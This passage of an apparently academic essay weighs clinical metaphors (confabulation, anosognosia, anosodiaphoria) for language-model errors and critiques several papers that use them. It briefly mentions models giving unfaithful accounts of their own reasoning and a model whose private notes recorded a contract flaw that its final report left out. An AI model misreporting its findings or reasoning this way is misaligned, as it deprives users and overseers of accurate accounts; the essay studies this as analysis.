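Words such as "anosognosia" and "confabulation" can refer to a pattern of behaviour, its cause or a state of mind. Confabulation, for example, implies sincerity, and it is unclear what sincerity would mean for a language model. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, argue that chatbots do not hallucinate, confabulate or bullshit, even metaphorically, because the human mind is the wrong comparison.

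Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, think a carefully chosen metaphor can improve understanding and prefer "confabulation" to "hallucination". Someone who hallucinates perceives something that is not there, while someone who confabulates fills a gap with a plausible story, which is closer to what a chatbot does. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* recommends "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for talk that is indifferent to the truth. That term avoids the medical comparison but still attributes an attitude to the chatbot.

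*The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part IV* (2026) defends the analogy most boldly, describing the parallel between chatbots' errors and confabulation in Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder, as formal rather than metaphorical. But it matches properties that are not the same, pairing a patient's belief in a false memory with the fluency of a model's text, and brain damage with a model's design. It also treats both patients and models as unable to review what they produce, although many models now correct their own reasoning before they answer.

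*Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* makes a more defensible comparison, limited to behaviour. It says that patients and models both fill gaps and produce coherent accounts, but through fundamentally different mechanisms. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) similarly calls models' explanations a "structural analog of confabulation". *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* applies Gazzaniga's interpreter to models but admits that the analogy is speculative. It suggests that models may describe a sequence of steps when the computation ran in parallel, as happened with Claude's sum.

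Other defenders argue that people are more like language models than they seem. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) argues that if Gazzaniga is even roughly right, human conscious experience partly consists of the same after-the-fact narration that worries people when models do it. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) uses split-brain patients as evidence that people make decisions by completing patterns. Both extend Gazzaniga's account from a few unusual patients to everyone, and those patients' answers only weakly support such a general claim.

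*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) shows how researchers can use clinical terms without claiming too much. It names patterns in damaged models' text after aphasia symptoms and lists what each name does not imply. For example, it counts made-up words as a phonological symptom, but the label does not imply a fault in planning speech sounds.

A clinical term can also suggest where a failure occurs. Fukui chose "anosodiaphoria" over "anosognosia" because the model's private notes seemed to record what was wrong with the contract. If they did, researchers should examine how the model turned its notes into a report rather than how it read the contract. "Anosognosia" fits the models with rounded weights less well, because the rounding did not remove an ability to report their bit-width. "Missing readout" describes their failure without implying an injury or a denial.
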